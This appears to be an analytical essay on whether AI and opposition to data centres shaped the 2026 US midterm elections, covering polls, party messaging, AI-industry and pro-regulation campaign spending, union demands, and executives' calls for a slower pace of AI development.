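Democrats won both houses of Congress. They gained at least seven Senate seats, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), published the morning after the election, and more than 40 House seats, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Analysts disagree about whether the issue of AI helped them, partly because the polls seem to contradict each other. The table combines results from *Was this the AI election?* (Mills, Gage, Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026).

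| Poll | What it asked | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, a Republican pollster, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% |
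| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

The exit poll let voters call several issues important, while the other polls made them choose one. A voter angry about her electricity bill might name the cost of living as her top issue and still call data centres a major factor. Christian Britschgi of Reason magazine thinks this is what happened, since voters' main worry about data centres is that they will raise electricity prices.

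In May, when Hall wrote that hardly anyone was voting on AI, about 1% of voters in contested districts named it as their top priority. By October the figure ranged from under 0.5% to 3%, depending on the question. On this measure, AI barely gained importance to voters during a summer of protests. It did overtake some older issues, with more people naming AI than crime, guns or racism in the battleground states polled by the New York Times and Siena.

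Some of the evidence that AI hurt Republicans is weak. Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were boosters, but it didn't compare them with the Republicans who won. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, about 12 of 15 losers would be boosters by chance.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. The poll was released by Climate Power, an advocacy group that has an interest in the result.

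But Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with nothing distinctive to offer. Democrats may also have used the issue mostly in districts where they were already struggling.

CBS News exit polls are more helpful because they connect opinions with votes. According to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Opposition to data centres was too widespread to separate the two sides, and for many Republicans it mattered less than their party.

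Of the two governors who changed course in August, Abbott lost in Texas and Shapiro won in Pennsylvania, as their parties did nationally.

The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI. University of Massachusetts researchers, in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), say more cautiously that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. The evidence best fits Hashim's conclusion that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Trump was unpopular for many reasons, and the Democrats gained more than 40 seats, so they would have won the House without this issue.

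Brad Carson, who leads the pro-regulation campaign network Public First, argues that a small group of committed voters can still matter in a close race. A politician who expects to win by 1% has good reason to fear the 1% who vote on AI. Hashim and colleagues note that gun safety and abortion have swung elections without being a top-five issue for most voters.

### What the parties offered

Democrats campaigned against data centres mainly by blaming them for high prices and calling them a favour to the rich. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. In almost half of the key House races, the party's campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in the messages it posts for allied groups. The committee concentrated on Republicans who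 had backed a bill giving data-centre developers $80 billion in tax breaks.

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data-centre plans than about living costs. Andrews won a seat that few had expected Democrats to take. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, after calling him "the face of data centers".

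Sanders has put more weight on jobs, and his report forecasting heavy losses came before the moratorium bill he wrote with Ocasio-Cortez. But he also argued that a pause would give democracy time to catch up with AI and spread its benefits beyond the richest, so his supporters can back the bill without believing the job forecast.

Other Democrats doubt that a moratorium would work nationally. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in a Newsweek discussion after the election that some regions want the investment and a national ban would be a mistake. Asked how politicians could answer workers' fears, he admitted there was no robust set of policies yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, which would be hard to enforce because it is difficult to tell whether AI caused a layoff.

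Republicans are divided between allies of the AI industry and populists. Trump has promoted data centres, and the industry's largest campaign donors want one federal law that would override state laws on AI. Populists distrust large technology companies and want states to keep the power to regulate AI, often to protect children from chatbots. They opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump's executive order against state AI laws that December was partly a response to such defeats.

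Most voters agree with the populists on pre-emption. In late 2025 a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that Americans opposed it by roughly three to one. The institute campaigns against pre-emption, and many respondents must have known little about it, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. But the institute focuses on children and families, and its poll gives Republicans a reason unrelated to jobs to oppose the industry.

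Some populists do talk about jobs. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring large employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The bill would only collect information, which fits the pattern Hall found among Republicans in state legislatures.

By the autumn of 2026, Republican campaigners were copying their opponents' attacks. Hashim and colleagues report that a Trump-backed super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money) criticised Democrats for their links to data centres. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

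In Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress, Republicans and Democrats had similar average scores on jobs, safety, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The public is less divided on data centres than Congress. In the University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed building them locally. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the Newsweek discussion, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the ballot results.

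Congress is now more likely to pass a strong AI law, according to Hashim. On his early count, Democrats could have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. He expects a bill early in 2027 with safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, although Trump would still have to sign it. His list includes nothing on employment, so the first major federal law to come out of this election could regulate dangerous models and do nothing for workers such as insurance clerks.

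### AI money on both sides

AI companies, their investors and their staff paid for much of the campaigning on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. The network argues that AI will bring abundance and that regulation would protect established companies and help China.

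Its main rival is Public First, which wants binding safety rules for the most advanced models. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave money to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Gage puts Anthropic's contribution at $40 million.

Gage also lists two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which she calls AI populists. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI-industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Both groups object mainly to who controls AI, and they want to make it embarrassing for candidates to accept the industry's money.

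According to Gage's count of federal filings, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million. Either way, supporters of regulation were not outspent, although their largest funder is an AI company.

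The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and $21.3 million of that (42%) went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future attacked him for helping to write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally.

After that, Leading the Future became more careful. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent money in three of them, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and its side lost all three. In October, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

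The Democrats Public First supported won and the Republicans it supported mostly lost, as would be expected in a Democratic wave even without its help. The populist groups reported that all 11 candidates they targeted had lost, but Husted is on both groups' lists, so there were only ten. Nine were Republicans, and the tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. His defeat is better evidence of the groups' influence than the other nine because a national swing against his party can't explain it.

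Win rates are not very informative in any case, because they include races that the candidate was already expected to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's largest network claimed a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Crypto also accounts for $170 million of White's widely quoted figure of $250 million for crypto and AI together. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* reports that, in the competitive races called by the morning after the election, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

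This result counts against the forecast that people who gain from AI will outweigh those who fear it, at least in elections. Investors had the most concentrated interest and plenty of money, yet they chose not to argue publicly about their own product. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

### What the unions asked for

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO started a programme that it described as putting workers first in AI. The federation asks for bargaining rights over new technology, limits on surveillance and automated firing, and training that workers help to design. Like the union leaders of the early 1960s, who wanted shorter hours and better pensions from automation, it did not ask for a general ban.

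State federations have turned the programme into bills. California's federation sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. The legislature passed it in 2025, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, as he had vetoed the Teamsters' bills on driverless trucks. Such a law helps employees who fear unfair treatment, but it would not stop a company from replacing them with AI.

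Teachers' unions have worked with both the AI industry and its opponents. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. A year later it was supporting Guardrails Alliance, which campaigned against the industry's political allies. These positions are compatible if the union wants a say in how schools use AI. A poll asking its members only whether they were for or against AI would not show this.

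The building trades unions still want the data centres. Their alliance with the industry polled Ohioans and found that opinion shifted from opposition to support after people heard the companies' promises. Ohio towns then voted against data centres in all 21 local measures. The alliance was new and may not have campaigned in those towns, but the result suggests that voters either never heard the promises or didn't believe them.

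Younger workers seem to have worries that the union programmes don't yet address. Union members in Michigan told Mamo that they feared spending years in training and going into debt for jobs that AI would then eliminate. Persily heard much the same from Stanford students, including skilled programmers. These are anecdotes from two people at a public discussion, but they match the payroll data, in which the losses fall on people aged 22 to 25.

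### Companies and employees who asked for a slower pace

People inside the industry also asked for limits. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI builds newer AI. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him.

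In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei has forecast mass unemployment more publicly than almost any other executive, but he proposed these rules for safety reasons.

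David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture means that a rule benefits the companies it is supposed to restrain. If testing and audits cost every developer $25 million per half-year, Anthropic would have paid about 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to Hashim and colleagues. A rival with revenue of $50 million would have paid half of its revenue.

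Sacks's objection is weaker if the law covers only the largest developers, because small rivals then pay nothing. It is weaker still against the waiting period, which would hold back the companies with the strongest models and let others catch up, so a company trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to start with it. The objection is stronger against rules for testing and approval, because their cost depends on details that the leading companies would help to write.

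Nick Penniman of Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, suspects the industry wants rules in name only. He summed up its message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

Others thought Amodei asked for too little. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo welcomed the proposal but complained that Amodei would not slow down alone. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to stop immediately. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares to the public.

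Executives who ask for rules could help workers who fear for their jobs, since a slower pace would give people more time to adjust. But the two groups may soon want different rules. A company could support 90-day waits between models and oppose any law that stops its customers from replacing staff with the current model.

### Other countries

Governments outside the United States mostly promote AI, as the parliamentary speeches showed. Unions there have made more direct demands about work than American voters have.

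Britain's Labour government published a plan in January 2025 to build data centres faster and spread AI through public services. That August, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions that helped to found the Labour Party, released a poll in which 51% of adults, and 62% of people aged 25 to 34, were worried about AI's effect on jobs. The TUC wanted the government to attach conditions to public money for AI research, so that it would not pay for machines to replace workers. Advocates for Californian farmworkers made the same demand of their university in 1979, but the TUC made it before AI had done much damage to jobs.

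Hyundai Motor showed its humanoid robot Atlas in January 2026 and said it planned to use the robots in its American factory from 2028. Within weeks, its South Korean union announced that no such robot would enter a workplace without the union's agreement. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, who has close ties to organised labour, replied that nobody could avoid the change. Like the American dockworkers and writers, the union acted early, about two years before the robots were due in a factory on another continent.

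Opposition to data centres in Europe started earlier and had different causes. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin after 2021 because it feared power shortages. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a local party that opposed a huge Meta data centre came first in the council elections of March 2022, and the company dropped the project that year. Both decisions came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so neither can have been a response to AI taking people's jobs.

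### How much of the opposition is about jobs

The Irish and Dutch cases support Hall and Yglesias's view that data-centre fights are ordinary land disputes, and so do the reasons Americans give for opposing data centres. Trapnell lists water, electricity demand, large sites and noise, while Betz (2026) mentions electricity costs and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. When University of Massachusetts researchers asked respondents to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% named environmental harm and 15% named quality of life. If each person gave one reason, at most 57% can have named jobs. The true share must be much lower, since the 57% also includes everyone worried about electricity bills.

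Land disputes don't usually become a national issue in a year. Ohio already had more than 200 data centres, and Britschgi writes that the issue barely existed in politics in 2025. Persily thinks wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, though he warns against dismissing the complaints about electricity and water as irrational. In Cygnal's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether companies would use them to collect more personal information, a suspicion few people have about warehouses, which also bring lorries and noise.

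Both accounts are probably partly right. Electricity, water and noise explain why individual towns voted no, while AI's reputation helps explain why so many did so at once and why people with no project nearby agree with them. Expected job loss is one part of that reputation, along with distrust of social media companies, fear of surveillance and resentment of billionaires. Executives have made job loss a larger part of it by predicting mass unemployment. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked systems that "no one asked for" and that promised to automate their jobs.

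A better test would compare towns that face similar projects and electricity prices but differ in how exposed their workers are to AI. If fear for jobs matters, towns with more clerks and programmers should vote against data centres by larger margins. The November results seem to offer little support for this idea, because voters in small Ohio towns were about as hostile to data centres as voters elsewhere.

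The table lists each group's stated reasons. The last column is a judgement of how much expected job loss explains the group's behaviour.

| Group | What it did | Main stated reasons | Part played by expected job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in local ballots | Opposed data centres in 40 of 41 votes | Electricity bills, water, land, noise | Small |
| Most Democratic candidates | Attacked data centres and their tax breaks | Cost of living, corruption | Small |
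| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Proposed a national moratorium | Jobs, wealth, democratic control | Large |
| Republican populists | Defended state AI laws | Children, state powers, distrust of technology companies | Small |
| Leading the Future | Backed candidates who favour light rules | Growth, competition with China | None |
| Public First | Backed candidates who favour safety rules | Catastrophic risks | Small |
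| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Campaigned against the industry's allies | Who controls AI | Moderate |
| Union federations | Sought laws on surveillance and automated firing | Fair treatment, a say in new technology | Large |
| Building trades | Supported data centres | Construction work | None; they expect to gain |
| AI executives and employees | Asked for a slower pace | Safety | Small |

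Expected job loss therefore explains much of what unions and the left of the Democratic Party did, but little of how most Americans voted. This fits neither of the main forecasts well. Hall expected few concrete demands before unemployment had risen by two points. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres without such a rise, and an outright ban is as punitive as any demand he had in mind. He can reply that these were land disputes, and the reasons people gave mostly support him.

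The forecast that opposition would form before job losses was more accurate for organised groups than for the public. It predicted that people who could see a threat to their own work would act early, and unions in America, Britain and South Korea did. It doesn't explain why 88% of voters in Monterey Park chose to ban data centres, which would have taken none of their jobs. Those voters could later become allies of displaced workers, because they already distrust the same companies, or they could lose interest if the companies start paying for their own electricity.
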